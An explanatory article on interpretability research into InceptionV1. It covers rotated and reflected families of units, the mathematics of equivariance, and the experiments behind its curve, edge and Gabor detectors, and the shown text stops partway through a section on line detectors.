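# Families of rotated and reflected units in vision networks, and the equivariance they form without being designed to

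## What it means for units to be rotated or reflected copies

A convolutional neural network for recognising images passes each image through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit computes a simple measurement from the output of the layer below. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts these measurements over many labelled photographs until the network's answers are mostly right. Researchers who later examine the units often find near-duplicates. One unit responds to a curve that bulges upward, another in the same layer responds to the same curve turned a little to the left, another to the curve turned further still, and so on around the circle. Nothing in the network's design imposes this arrangement.

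A family is a set of units in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one curve at different angles. Families help people work out what a network computes, because understanding one member means mostly understanding the rest. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) collected many examples of units that are copies of each other except for rotation, mirror reflection, size or hue. They report at least some such copies in every network they had studied that was trained on natural images. Most of their examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier published in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its first five layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b) have 1,056 units in total and contain most of the known families.

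That shortcut is only safe if the members really are copies, and "copy" here has a fairly exact meaning.

### Layers, units and tuning curves

A convolutional layer uses small grids of numbers called filters. It lays a filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each number in the filter (a weight) by the value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one step and repeats. The totals form a new grid, the feature map, which records how well each place in the input matches the filter. InceptionV1 then applies a ReLU, which sets every negative total to zero. A unit is one filter together with its feature map, so it acts as the same detector at every position in the image. The original papers call it a "neuron".

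Above the first layer, a filter has a separate grid of weights for each unit it reads from. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an introduction to this line of research, describes the link from an early curve unit to a later one as a 5×5 grid. When the early unit is active at a given spot, it excites the later unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Each layer reads from patches of the layer below, so a unit's receptive field, the region of the original image that can affect one of its responses, grows with depth. By mixed3b, it is large enough for units to detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

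Orientation is the angle at which a pattern lies. For a curve, this can be the direction in which it bulges, measured anticlockwise from an agreed zero. If an experimenter turns a curve step by step and plots one unit's response against the angle, the result is a tuning curve, whose peak marks the unit's preferred orientation. Tuning curves come from visual neuroscience, where researchers use them to describe cells in animal brains. A joint tuning curve plots all the members of a family together, measured on the same stimuli. If the units are copies, the plot should show one bump repeated at different places along the angle axis.

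### Equivariance

The mathematical name for the relation between copies is equivariance. A function f is equivariant under a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set and every input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Here x is an image and f(x) is the list of responses it produces. The left side is the network's responses to the transformed image, and the right side is its responses to the original image, transformed afterwards. The letter g therefore stands for two different operations, one on a grid of pixels and one on a list of responses. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, distinguish them by writing Φ(T_g x) = T′_g Φ(x), where T acts on the image and T′ acts on the responses. They require both operations to combine in the same way as the transformations themselves, so that two quarter-turns in a row have the same effect as a half-turn.

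Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing, so the responses stay the same when the input changes. Cohen and Welling argue that equivariance is generally more useful inside a network, because invariant features give no way to check whether parts are arranged correctly. A circle detector, for example, needs curves that bulge outward on every side. If its input came from units that responded the same way to a curve at any angle, it could not distinguish a circle from a jumble of arcs.

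The equation alone is a weak condition. If no two images ever gave the same responses, a suitable T′ would always exist, since one could recover the image from its responses, transform it, and run the network again. The claim is informative only if T′ is restricted. For families of copies, T′ may move responses to other positions in the feature maps and from one unit to another, but it may not change their values.

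Convolution guarantees equivariance to shifts without any unit needing a partner. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 into the responses 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, where the 5 marks the edge. If the image moves one pixel to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, the responses become 0, 0, 5, 0, 0. In general, the response of a filter w at position p of an image x is the sum over all positions q of x(q)·w(q − p). If the image moves by t, this becomes the sum of x(q − t)·w(q − p). Relabelling the positions gives the sum of x(q)·w(q − (p − t)), which is the old response at p − t. So the whole feature map moves by t, apart from effects at the borders and from layers that skip positions.

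Rotation is different because a convolutional layer slides its filters across the image but does not rotate them. Cohen and Welling show that applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same feature map as rotating the filter by the same angle in the opposite direction, applying it to the original image, and then rotating the resulting map. The responses reappear in another feature map if the layer happens to contain that rotated filter, and are otherwise lost. They therefore note that when an ordinary network learns rotated copies of one filter, the stack of feature maps is equivariant, although no single map is.

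### Four units and a quarter-turn

A made-up family has four curve units, which prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each unit responds with exp(−d²/(2·45²)), where d is the angle in degrees between the curve in the image and the curve the unit prefers. This tuning curve is bell-shaped, or Gaussian, with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The table gives the responses at the centre of the image, which stays in place when the image turns.

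| Angle of the curve | Unit at 0° | Unit at 90° | Unit at 180° | Unit at 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 110° | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 200° | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 290° | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 65° | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

When the curve makes a quarter-turn, from 20 to 110 degrees, each of the four numbers moves one place to the right, and the last one wraps round to the front. Four quarter-turns bring back the original list. In the equation, then, g turns the image on the left side and permutes the units on the right. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, write the same rule as four matrices of zeros and ones. *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) describes a network designed to follow this rule. Its feature maps come in groups of four, and rotating the image cyclically permutes the maps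 within each group.

When an image rotates, responses away from its centre also change position. *Learning to Convolve* (2019) describes both movements, in which each map rotates by the same angle as the image and the maps "roll" along the rotation axis. Filters above the first layer take these maps as input, so their rotated copies need weights that are rotated in space and that also switch which lower units they read from. Olah and colleagues found this pattern in InceptionV1's weights.

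In the last row of the table, the curve has turned by 45 degrees, from 20 to 65, and the responses are 0.35, 0.86, 0.04 and 0.00, which are not a reordering of the first row. This mismatch does not depend on the shape of the tuning curves. When a curve lies at one unit's preferred orientation, that unit gives its maximum response. If a rotation only permutes the family's responses, some unit must also give its maximum after the rotation, so some unit must prefer the curve's new orientation. The rotation must therefore carry every preferred orientation onto another one. With four evenly spaced units, only multiples of 90 degrees do this, and with ten units, only multiples of 36. At angles in between, the responses change smoothly from one permutation to the next, and strict equivariance fails.

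Weiler and Cesa note that a grid of square pixels maps exactly onto itself only under quarter-turns and reflections across four axes. Any other rotation requires estimating new pixel values from old ones, so even a network designed for finer angles is only approximately equivariant to them. Olah and colleagues accordingly say "at least approximately" when they treat InceptionV1's ten curve units as a case of the formal definition.

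Equivariance can also take forms other than permutation. Two units whose responses are the cosine and the sine of the curve's angle would be equivariant under every rotation, however small, because a fixed recipe for mixing the two old responses gives the two new ones. A ReLU breaks this equivariance, because it turns the pair at 180 degrees, (−1, 0), into (0, 0) and does the same to the pair at every angle from there to 270. *Steerable CNNs* (2016), a later paper by Cohen and Welling, points out that permutations avoid the problem, since reordering a list and then applying the ReLU to each entry gives the same result as applying the ReLU first. For signed responses like the cosine and sine, one remedy in that paper is to keep both the positive part and the negative part of each number, which here gives four units that prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Separate copies thus suit networks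 with ReLUs well, though this alone does not explain why training produces them.

A permuted family also makes invariance easy to compute. The largest number in each of the first four rows is 0.91, whichever unit it comes from, so a later unit that took the maximum over the family would respond equally to all four angles.

### How many copies a pattern can have

Patterns that look the same after a rotation or a reflection have fewer distinct copies. The number of distinct copies is the number of transformations divided by the number that leave the pattern unchanged, because each distinct copy arises from the same number of transformations.

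Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, applied 16 rotations, at steps of 22.5 degrees, and 16 reflections to the images fed to InceptionV1, which makes 32 transformations in all. (Gorton labels this set D32, after its size; Weiler and Cesa would call it D16, after the number of rotations.) For patterns that line up with the mirror axes of the set, the counts are these:

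| Pattern | What leaves it unchanged | Number | Distinct copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape with no symmetry, such as an F | doing nothing | 1 | 32 |
| Curve (a simple arc) | doing nothing; reflection in its own axis | 2 | 16 |
| S-curve | doing nothing; a half-turn | 2 | 16, in two mirror-image sets of 8 |
| Unpolarised line | doing nothing; a half-turn; reflection along or across the line | 4 | 8 |
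| Upright cross | four quarter-turns; four reflections | 8 | 4 |
| Circle | everything | 32 | 1 |

"Unpolarised" means the detector does not distinguish the two sides of the line. If it required dark on one side and light on the other, a half-turn or a reflection across the line would swap the sides. Only two transformations would then leave the pattern unchanged, and there would be 16 copies instead of 8.

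The rows for the curve and the S-curve have the same total, but reflection affects the two shapes differently. An arc is symmetric about the direction in which it bulges, so reflecting it gives the same result as rotating it. For example, an arc that bulges toward 30 degrees will bulge toward 150 degrees after a left-right reflection, just as it would after a rotation by 120 degrees. Each of the 16 curves therefore arises twice among the 32 transformations, once by rotation and once by reflection. The reflections add no new curves, but they reverse the order of the family. In the four-unit example, a mirror along the axis of the 0-degree unit turns the responses 0.91, 0.30, 0.00, 0.05 into 0.91, 0.05, 0.00, 0.30, swapping the values of the units at 90 and 270 degrees and leaving the other two unchanged. An S-curve has no mirror axis. Its reflection is a backwards S, which no rotation in the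 plane can produce, so a network could have units for the S at every angle and none for the backwards S.

Several families of units in InceptionV1 follow this arithmetic. Olah and colleagues observe that some rotated families wrap around at 180 degrees, as lines do, and that hatch-texture detectors wrap around at 90. They list S-curve detectors among the units that come in horizontally flipped pairs. Gorton found a curve feature that matched itself only after a full 360-degree turn and a line feature that matched itself after 180. The same counting applies to colour. Colour-contrast units respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so moving both hues 180 degrees around the colour wheel swaps them, which has the same effect as rotating the pattern by 180 degrees. A grid of 16 angles by 8 hues would therefore contain 64 distinct patterns, not 128.

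These are counts of possible copies. The number 16 depends on the steps the experimenter chose, and a trained network may have ten units, seven, or only one. The rule predicts where a family should start to repeat and whether reflection should produce any copies that rotation does not.

### Three separate predictions

To say that a set of units consists of rotated copies is to make more than one claim, and the claims can fail independently.

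Equal tuning shape means the members' tuning curves differ only in position. If unit k prefers the angle φ_k, its response to a pattern at angle θ should be t(θ − φ_k), where t is the same function for the whole family. A member violates this prediction if its curve is half as tall, is twice as wide, or has a second bump on the far side.

Even spacing means that the units' preferred orientations are equal angles apart, so ten units that cover a full turn should be spaced 36 degrees apart. Units can have equal shapes without being evenly spaced, and in animals the distribution of preferred orientations is known to be uneven. Henderson and Serences (2021) cite evidence that the visual cortex over-represents vertical and horizontal orientations, increasingly so with age, and that rearing kittens or mice among contours of a single orientation can change the distribution. Photographs also contain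 many horizons and walls, so a network trained on them could plausibly end up with uneven spacing too.

A family has full coverage, or tiling, if at least one member responds strongly at every angle. A range of angles where no member does is a gap. In presenting evidence on InceptionV1's curve units, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) uses the label "family" for the claim that the units together span all orientations.

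An exact permutation requires units with equal shapes and even spacing, but they don't need to cover every angle. Ten identical, evenly spaced, very narrow units would exchange responses exactly under each 36-degree turn but miss most of the angles in between. An irregular set of units can also cover every angle without any rotation permuting them. A plot that shows a bump at every angle is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it looks, and a test of copying should also report the units' shapes and spacing.

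### Ten units on a circle

The example below shows how much coverage depends on the width of the tuning curves. Its numbers are illustrative. It uses ten units because Olah and colleagues count ten curve units in mixed3b, and Cammarata and colleagues describe the measured tuning curves as Gaussian-like, but the widths are convenient values, not measurements from any network.

In a simple example, ten units have preferred orientations spaced every 36 degrees from 0 to 324, and each has a Gaussian tuning curve with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 18 degrees. When a curve in the image lies exactly at one unit's preferred orientation, that unit contributes 1 to the summed response and its two neighbours contribute about 0.135 each, for a total of 1.27. When the curve lies halfway between two preferred orientations, the nearest two units contribute 0.61 each and the next two add about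 0.02 together, for a total of 1.24. The sum stays within about 1.4% of its mean of 1.25 at every orientation, so a later unit that simply added up the family's responses would respond almost equally to the curve at any angle.

Halving the standard deviation to 9 degrees while keeping the same spacing makes the sum 1.00 at each preferred orientation and only 0.27 halfway between, a ripple of about 58% around a mean of 0.63. For evenly spaced Gaussian curves, the ripple as a share of the mean is close to 2·exp(−2π²σ²/Δ²), where σ is the standard deviation and Δ the spacing. Because the ratio σ/Δ is squared inside an exponential, modest changes in width have large effects on the ripple. Increasing the number of narrow units to sixteen, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, would reduce the ripple to about 8.5%.

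Whether the ten narrow units leave gaps depends on how strong a response has to be to count. If a unit must reach half its maximum, each covers about 21 degrees out of every 36, leaving about 40% of the circle uncovered. If a tenth of the maximum is enough, there are no gaps. Any claim that a family tiles the circle depends on such a threshold, even if unstated.

In networks with built-in rotation, extra copies eventually stop helping. Weiler and Cesa tested networks with different numbers of orientations on randomly rotated and reflected handwritten digits. The error fell as orientations were added, then levelled off at around 8 to 12 orientations. This was one small task, and the result doesn't show how many copies a network will learn when rotation isn't built in.

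Uneven spacing does less harm than one might expect. With the wide curves (standard deviation 18 degrees), moving one unit 12 degrees out of place lowers the sum to about 68% of the original mean in the middle of the widened interval and raises it to about 130% in the middle of the narrowed one. Every angle still has a unit that responds at 0.41 or more, but only a full turn now maps the family exactly onto itself.

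Removing one of the ten units is worse. Again with the wide curves, the sum at the missing unit's preferred angle falls from 1.27 to 0.27, about 21% of its former value, and all of that 0.27 comes from the two neighbours. With the narrow curves, less than 0.1% would remain. The other nine tuning curves still have identical shapes, so comparing shapes alone would not reveal the missing unit.

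## Curve detectors tested with rotated photographs and drawn curves

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the curve detectors probably the best-characterised units in the network. This is largely due to Cammarata and colleagues, who spent months studying the ten curve units in mixed3b. They separate four claims that people often conflate when they say a unit detects curves: curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that often appears alongside them; the unit responds to many sorts of curve; it has no meaningful second function; and the ten units together span all orientations.

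In the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves and about the importance of families. According to the curve study's contribution notes, Olah had already noticed the curve family in mid-2018 and soon began prototyping tuning curves and response maps for it. Wandell's criticism seems to have made these prototypes more central to the argument, though it is hard to tell how much would have happened without him.

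### Rotating photographs

The joint tuning experiment needs only the trained network and some photographs. The experimenters pick one of the ten curve units and collect ImageNet images that excite it. They rotate these images step by step and record the responses of all ten units at each angle. These responses make up the joint tuning curve.

As the images rotate, the first unit's response fades and the unit with the next preferred orientation starts to respond. This repeats around the circle, so the plot has one bump per unit.

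Unrotated photographs give a rough idea of how wide the bumps are. For one of the ten units, unit 379 of mixed3b (written 3b:379 in the original papers), Cammarata and colleagues sorted random images by its response before the ReLU. The images near zero mostly showed straight lines or had no arcs, but some held curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative responses came from curves more than 45 degrees away. If every unit stops responding at about 45 degrees on either side, each covers roughly 90 degrees and the ten cover roughly 900 in total. On average, two or three units would then respond to a curve at any given angle, though some angles may have less cover than others.

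The experiment used the same photographs for all ten units, so it could distinguish rotated copies of one detector from units that respond to different objects. Suppose one unit detected the tops of wheels and another the bottoms of bowls. The images that most excited each unit would show arcs at two different angles, and someone who looked only at those images might well conclude that the units were copies. But a photograph of a wheel turned upside down still shows a wheel, so the bowl unit would not be expected to respond to it. In the experiment, the units responded in turn as the photographs rotated, which shows that whatever excites one unit in these photographs also excites the others once it has turned far enough.

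Rotating a photograph does not show which feature the units respond to. Everything else in the picture rotates too, such as shading, texture and the numerals on a clock face, so a feature that usually accompanies curves would activate one unit after another just as a curve would. A photograph may also contain several contours, and a second bump in a unit's tuning curve could come from another edge in the same image reaching the unit's preferred orientation.

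The choice of images also makes the comparison of peak heights somewhat unfair. The experimenters select images to which the starting unit responds strongly, and some of that strength may come from details that happen to suit this unit slightly better than its neighbours. The starting unit's peak could then be too high, making two near-copies look more different than they are. Repeating the test from each of the ten units and comparing the results would help correct for this.

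Cammarata and colleagues present their results as plots. They give no numerical equivariance error, meaning a figure for how far the measured responses depart from an exact exchange between units. Such a figure would not be hard to define. If r_k(θ) is the response of unit k to a curve at angle θ, φ_k is the angle that unit prefers, and t(θ) is the average of the ten tuning curves after they have all been shifted to peak at zero, one candidate is

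E = Σ_k Σ_θ [r_k(φ_k + θ) − t(θ)]² / Σ_k Σ_θ r_k(φ_k + θ)².

The sums run over the ten units and all the tested angles. E is zero when the tuning curves differ only in position, but it can be small even when one unit matches the others badly. If nine units were identical and the tenth had the same shape at half the height, E would be only about 2.4%. E also doesn't measure how the curves are spaced. A plot of all ten curves would show both problems, so the plots are the right thing to publish first. However, readers can't tell from the plots whether this family is more exactly symmetric than another one, or than the same family in a different network.

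### Drawing curves from scratch

Photographs allow few controlled changes. An experimenter can rotate a picture of a clock, for example, but can't easily flatten the clock's rim without changing anything else. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own curves, varying orientation and curvature, and recorded each unit's response to every combination. The result is a heatmap for each unit, with orientation on one axis, curvature on the other, and colour showing the strength of the response.

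The idea of varying curvature as well as angle came from experiments on curve-selective cells in animals. In one study of this kind, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) showed a large set of shapes to cells in V4, an intermediate visual area of the brain. Most cells responded best to shapes with a particular piece of boundary in a particular place, such as a concave curve on the right. Gaussian functions of curvature and position fitted the responses much better than functions of edge orientation did. Varying a second property also helps to show whether the result for the first is robust, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) mentions in connection with its own drawn stimuli.

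The best drawings excited the units to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average response to the dataset. These drawings had an orientation and curvature close to those in the images that the researchers had generated by adjusting pixels to excite the same units. A bare drawing evidently contains most of what a curve unit needs to respond, so texture, shading and recognisable objects can't be essential. This answers much of what the rotated photographs left open.

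A response of 24 standard deviations is rare, but some photographs could perhaps match it. It would be practically impossible if curve units had normally distributed responses, but they don't. Unit 379 is silent in 89% of cases, and the probability of a positive response falls exponentially with its size. If the standard deviation refers to the output after the ReLU, a distribution of that shape produces a value 24 standard deviations above its mean about twice in a million draws. Gorton, who repeated the test with the same kind of drawings, also reports responses in standard deviations to show how unusual such strong responses are.

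#### Why the strong responses form triangles

The measured regions on the heatmap are closer to triangles than to the vertical stripe that a unit responding only to the curve's angle would produce. They are narrow where the curves are nearly straight and wide where the curves are tight. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this shape to how many orientations a curve contains. A circle contains curves bulging in every direction, a straight line contains none, and arcs fall in between.

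A little geometry makes the explanation precise. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians from one end to the other. If the middle of the arc bulges towards θ, its parts bulge towards every direction from θ − L/(2r) to θ + L/(2r). Suppose a unit that prefers φ responds whenever some part of the arc comes within w of φ. It then responds to every arc for which

|θ − φ| ≤ w + L/(2r).

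The width of this range grows in proportion to 1/r, which is the curvature. Plotted against curvature, the region therefore has straight sloping sides.

With arcs 120 pixels long and a tolerance w of 15 degrees (made-up values), the unit would respond over about 145 degrees of orientation when the radius is 60 pixels, 59 degrees when it is 240, and 37 degrees when it is 960. Ten evenly spaced units would be 36 degrees apart, so their responses would overlap heavily on the tightest arcs and barely overlap on the flattest. A statement about how well the family covers the circle should therefore give the curvature of the arcs used. The real units' responses weaken gradually instead of cutting off as this rule implies, and the triangles have wispy edges because tiny changes in a drawing can alter the response sharply.

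#### Colour, fill and corners

In other drawings, Cammarata and colleagues varied properties that a curve detector ought to ignore, colouring the curves and filling them in to make solid shapes. They report that the units are largely invariant to colour, brightness and texture, which matches what they had seen in photographs.

The units are not completely indifferent to colour. Olah and colleagues note that they respond somewhat more when the two sides of a curve have different colours, though which colours appear may not matter. The units also respond a little more to short lines that cross the curve at right angles, which the researchers call combing. They offer several explanations, including spokes and clock markings in the training photographs, but favour none of them. Tests that changed only the orientation and curvature of a drawn arc would not have revealed combing.

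It is harder to tell whether the units respond specifically to curves or to almost any shape at the right orientation. One reason for doubt is that they tolerate a wide range of radii, and at the far end of that range they respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. The researchers could not test every possible shape, so they chose corners, each made of two straight lines that meet at an angle, as a test case.

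On the heatmap, corners produce two separate bands instead of a filled triangle. In each band, one of the corner's two sides lines up with a tangent of the unit's preferred curve. The response is strongest where the bands meet, at the corner that most resembles a curve at the preferred orientation. The triangle rule accounts for this pattern. A corner has only the two outermost directions of an arc, so the responses lie along the triangle's two sloping sides and the middle stays empty.

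The next test used a series of shapes that change gradually from corners into arcs. With each rounder set, the strongest response grew, and the space between the two bands filled in until it became the triangle. This is better evidence than a single comparison of arcs with corners, because the response rises with roundness, the property that is supposed to cause it. It also shows that the preference is graded, since corners excite curve units too, but less. The experiment leaves open how the units respond to shapes outside this series.

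#### What a grid of drawings can miss

Drawn curves let the experimenter control the stimulus, but they are artificial, and the experimenter has to choose which properties to vary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) lists the orientation of curves among the tuning dimensions that people have found by hand. The photographs that activated the units most strongly suggested that orientation and curvature matter, and the drawings confirmed it. A grid of drawings that varies only those two properties would not reveal a third that mattered just as much.

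Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with neurons. *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats classic tuning curves as slices through a higher-dimensional landscape. Wang and Ponce started from images that strongly excited a neuron and measured its responses as they altered those images. Tuning around the peaks was smooth and bell-shaped over a wide range of changes. On this view, the orientation-curvature heatmap is a two-dimensional slice. Ten units could match on this slice and still differ elsewhere, for instance if one also responded to a texture.

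The slice still captures a characteristic pattern of responses for each unit, which makes units simple to compare. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by hand and tested them on the same drawn stimuli as InceptionV1's own units. The responses of the artificial units approximated those of the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

### Radial tuning curves and echoes

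Ten heatmaps take up a lot of room, and comparing several layers would need dozens. Cammarata, one of the researchers, suggested a more compact plot, the radial tuning curve. It wraps the angle axis around a circle, so that direction from the centre shows the orientation of the stimulus and distance shows the strength of the response, usually in standard deviations.

Each unit's responses then form a petal that points towards its preferred orientation. A long petal means a strong peak response, and a wide one means a broad tuning curve. A full family looks like a flower, and a gap in its orientations appears as an empty sector. A unit that responded equally at every angle would form a circle around the centre. In the four-unit example of the previous section, the petal of the unit that prefers 0 degrees would reach a distance of 1 from the centre at 0 degrees, 0.61 at 45 degrees and 0.14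 at 90.

A polar plot suits angles because 0 and 360 degrees meet, whereas an ordinary graph splits the bump of a unit that prefers 0 degrees between its left and right edges. The polar plot doesn't show curvature, so two families with similar plots can still respond to different radii. Doubling the length of a unit's petal without changing its angular width also quadruples the petal's area, which makes the strongest units look more dominant than they are.

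The researchers used radial plots to compare curve units in four successive layers. The earliest, in conv2d2, are small and come in two types. Concentric-curve units respond most strongly to several nested arcs at the same orientation, and combed-edge units respond to a line with smaller lines protruding from it at right angles. The plots of these early units show a main petal and a faint one 180 degrees away, which the researchers call an echo. Units in mixed3a that respond to single curves still have echoes, but the ten curve units in mixed3b do not.

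| Layer | Curve units described | Responses away from the preferred orientation |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | small units for concentric curves and combed edges | weak echo at 180 degrees |
| mixed3a | units for single curves, similar in many ways to those in mixed3b | echo at 180 degrees |
| mixed3b | the ten main curve units | no echo |
| mixed4a | several units, better described as detectors of particular objects | two other angles, in the case of unit 406 |

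The echoes may arise because curve units partly detect straight lines. An arc that bulges upward and one that bulges downward are both roughly horizontal in the middle, so such a unit will respond somewhat to either. Later units could remove the ambiguity by inhibition. In the weights between the two layers, Olah and colleagues found that a curve unit in mixed3a inhibits the mixed3b unit for the opposite orientation, which should cancel an echo. The photographs with the most negative values for unit 379 also fit this account, since they contained curves facing well away from its preferred direction.

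Units with echoes can still be rotated copies of each other. If every member of the family had the same large bump and the same small bump opposite it, rotating a curve would still shift the whole pattern of responses from one unit to the next. But an echo makes a weak response ambiguous, because it could come from a poor curve at the preferred angle or a good one facing the other way. The mixed3b units are better curve detectors because they lack echoes, but that alone doesn't make them better copies of each other.

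By mixed4a, describing units in terms of curves begins to break down. Unit 406 in that layer appears at first to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds confusingly at two other angles. Photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues consider it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They use it as an example of how subjective labelling units can be. Rotated arcs were the wrong stimuli for this unit, and measuring its tuning curve more precisely would not have fixed the problem.

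### Labelling photographs by hand

Both experiments begin from a suspicion that the units detect curves and then present them with curves. Neither shows what the units respond to most of the time. To find out, Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs for unit 379 without seeing how strongly each had excited it. He used four groups:

- curve, if the image had a curve at a similar orientation to the unit's preferred one and the curve crossed most of the width of the image;
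- imperfect curve, if there was a similar curve with a clear defect, such as being too flat, broken by an angle or slightly off orientation;
- opposing curve, if there was a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation;
- unrelated, if there was no curve.

The researchers divided unit 379's responses into bins of width 100 and drew the same number of photographs at random from each, because a plain random sample would have contained hardly any strong responses. The labels separated cleanly by response size, and the unit was highly selective for curves when it responded strongly.

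The results look worse when images are counted at their natural frequencies. Strong responses are so rare that they can't be seen on a plot of probability, and the unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. A simple calculation gives their explanation some support. If the unit doesn't respond to 89% of images and 2% of those are wrongly labelled as curves, the mislabelled images make up 1.8% of all images, easily more than the share that excites the unit strongly. For this reason, the researchers did not publish a precision-recall curve, a standard plot that would show how many of the detections are right and how many of the curves the unit finds.

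They instead weighted the images by response, measuring the share of a unit's average output that came from images with a given label. The average output is the sum of each possible response multiplied by its probability. For unit 379, images labeled as curves or imperfect curves supplied 55% of the average output.

That number is the share of the unit's average output that comes from images in which a person would see a suitable curve, perfect or imperfect. It is easy to misread as an accuracy rate or as the proportion of curves that the unit detects. Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit gives 0 for 89% of images, 50 for 10% and 500 for 1%. Its average output is 0.10 × 50 + 0.01 × 500 = 10, half from the weak responses and half from the strong. If curves and imperfect curves make up 20% of the weakly exciting images and 90% of the strongly exciting ones, they supply 0.2 × 5 + 0.9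 × 5 = 5.5, or 55% of the average output, but they make up only about 26% of the images that excite the unit.

The weighting is reasonable because later layers receive the size of the response, not just whether the unit fired. Cammarata and colleagues call the measure conservative because high responses may matter even more than the weighting assumes, for example when a later step keeps only the largest value in a neighbourhood. The remaining 45% is still large, and they attribute it to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the unit misfire.

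The researchers found evidence for the mistakes by examining the images again. For each image, they multiplied the responses of the mixed3a units by the weights leading to unit 379, which gives each earlier unit's contribution, and generated a picture of the patterns behind the largest contributions. Many images that Cammarata had labelled unrelated produced pictures of subtle curves. He had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves and could no longer tell whether the faint ones were real. The researchers conclude that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person does.

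They may be right, but the check is less independent than it looks. Unit 379 gets much of its excitation from earlier curve and line units, so a picture of what excited it will tend to contain curves even when it responds by mistake. Labels from new people with no stake in the result, who worked from the original photographs and had time to rest their eyes, would be more convincing.

The labelling also covered only one of the ten units. Cammarata and colleagues expected the core ideas to apply to the whole family, and labelling thousands more images to make sure would be tedious. The tests with rotated photographs and drawn curves support extending the findings to the other nine units for responses to curves. They can't show that those units have the same unexplained 45%, because one unit's response to something other than a curve need not appear, rotated, in the others.

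## Edge, line and high-low frequency detectors across orientations

Rotated edge detectors are the most familiar example of copied units. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so their weights can be viewed as images of what they detect, and researchers have often noticed the same basic pattern repeated at many angles. However, researchers have published much less evidence for InceptionV1's edge and line families than for its curve units.

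### Edges in the first two layers

Most units in conv2d0 are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out from its centre. Its weight at the point (x, y) is

g(x, y) = cos(2πf·u + φ) · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²)), with u = x·cos θ + y·sin θ.

Here u is the distance across the stripes, f sets how closely they are packed, θ is the orientation, σ is the size of the patch, and φ is the phase, which determines where the light and dark stripes fall. The copies are rougher in InceptionV1 than in many other networks. Olah and colleagues illustrated them with a later version of the network because its first-layer weights are cleaner. This is probably because of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training.

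Gabor filters in conv2d0 almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Whether the partners are also rotated copies depends on the phase φ, because a half-turn changes φ to −φ. If φ is 90 degrees, the filter is light on one side of its centre and dark on the other. A half-turn negates every weight, so the negative partner is the same edge detector rotated by 180 degrees. If φ is zero, the filter has a light stripe through its centre, and a half-turn leaves it unchanged. Its partner has a dark stripe there, and no rotation of the first filter can produce it.

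The pairs are useful because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a filter's total is z, the filter outputs z only when z is positive, and its partner outputs −z when z is negative. Their outputs add up to |z|, which stays the same when light and dark are swapped.

Units in conv2d1 called complex Gabors combine several conv2d0 filters of similar orientation, including these opposite-sign partners. They respond to an edge at roughly one angle, largely regardless of its exact position or which side is dark. In a simplified case, as matching stripes slide across a Gabor filter, its output before rectification varies as cos p, where p is the phase of the stripes. After rectification, an opposite-sign pair adds up to |cos p|, which still drops to zero twice per cycle. Adding a second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, gives |cos p| + |sin p|, which stays between 1 and about 1.41. The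 combined response of the four filters therefore never falls below 71% of its maximum. The name comes from complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that behave similarly.

Generated pictures of a unit's preferred stimulus can easily miss this tolerance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, considered a model complex cell whose response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase. Adjusting an image to maximise that response yields a single Gabor patch, just as it does for a cell that responds only when the stripes are in one exact place. They therefore generated batches of images that all excited a unit strongly but differed from each other as much as possible. In one layer of VGG-19, another classifier trained on ImageNet, this made the distance between the closest images in a batch 2 to 100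 times larger, while the average response stayed above 90% of its maximum. Some VGG-19 units responded almost equally at every phase. Units with random weights tolerated much less variation, so training must have produced most of the tolerance.

### Families that repeat after a half-turn or a quarter-turn

In conv2d2, about 25% of the units are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a patch of stripes. The layer's 3×3 filters can combine Gabor responses at neighbouring positions to detect a line. Line units respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern, such as a small curve tangent to the line.

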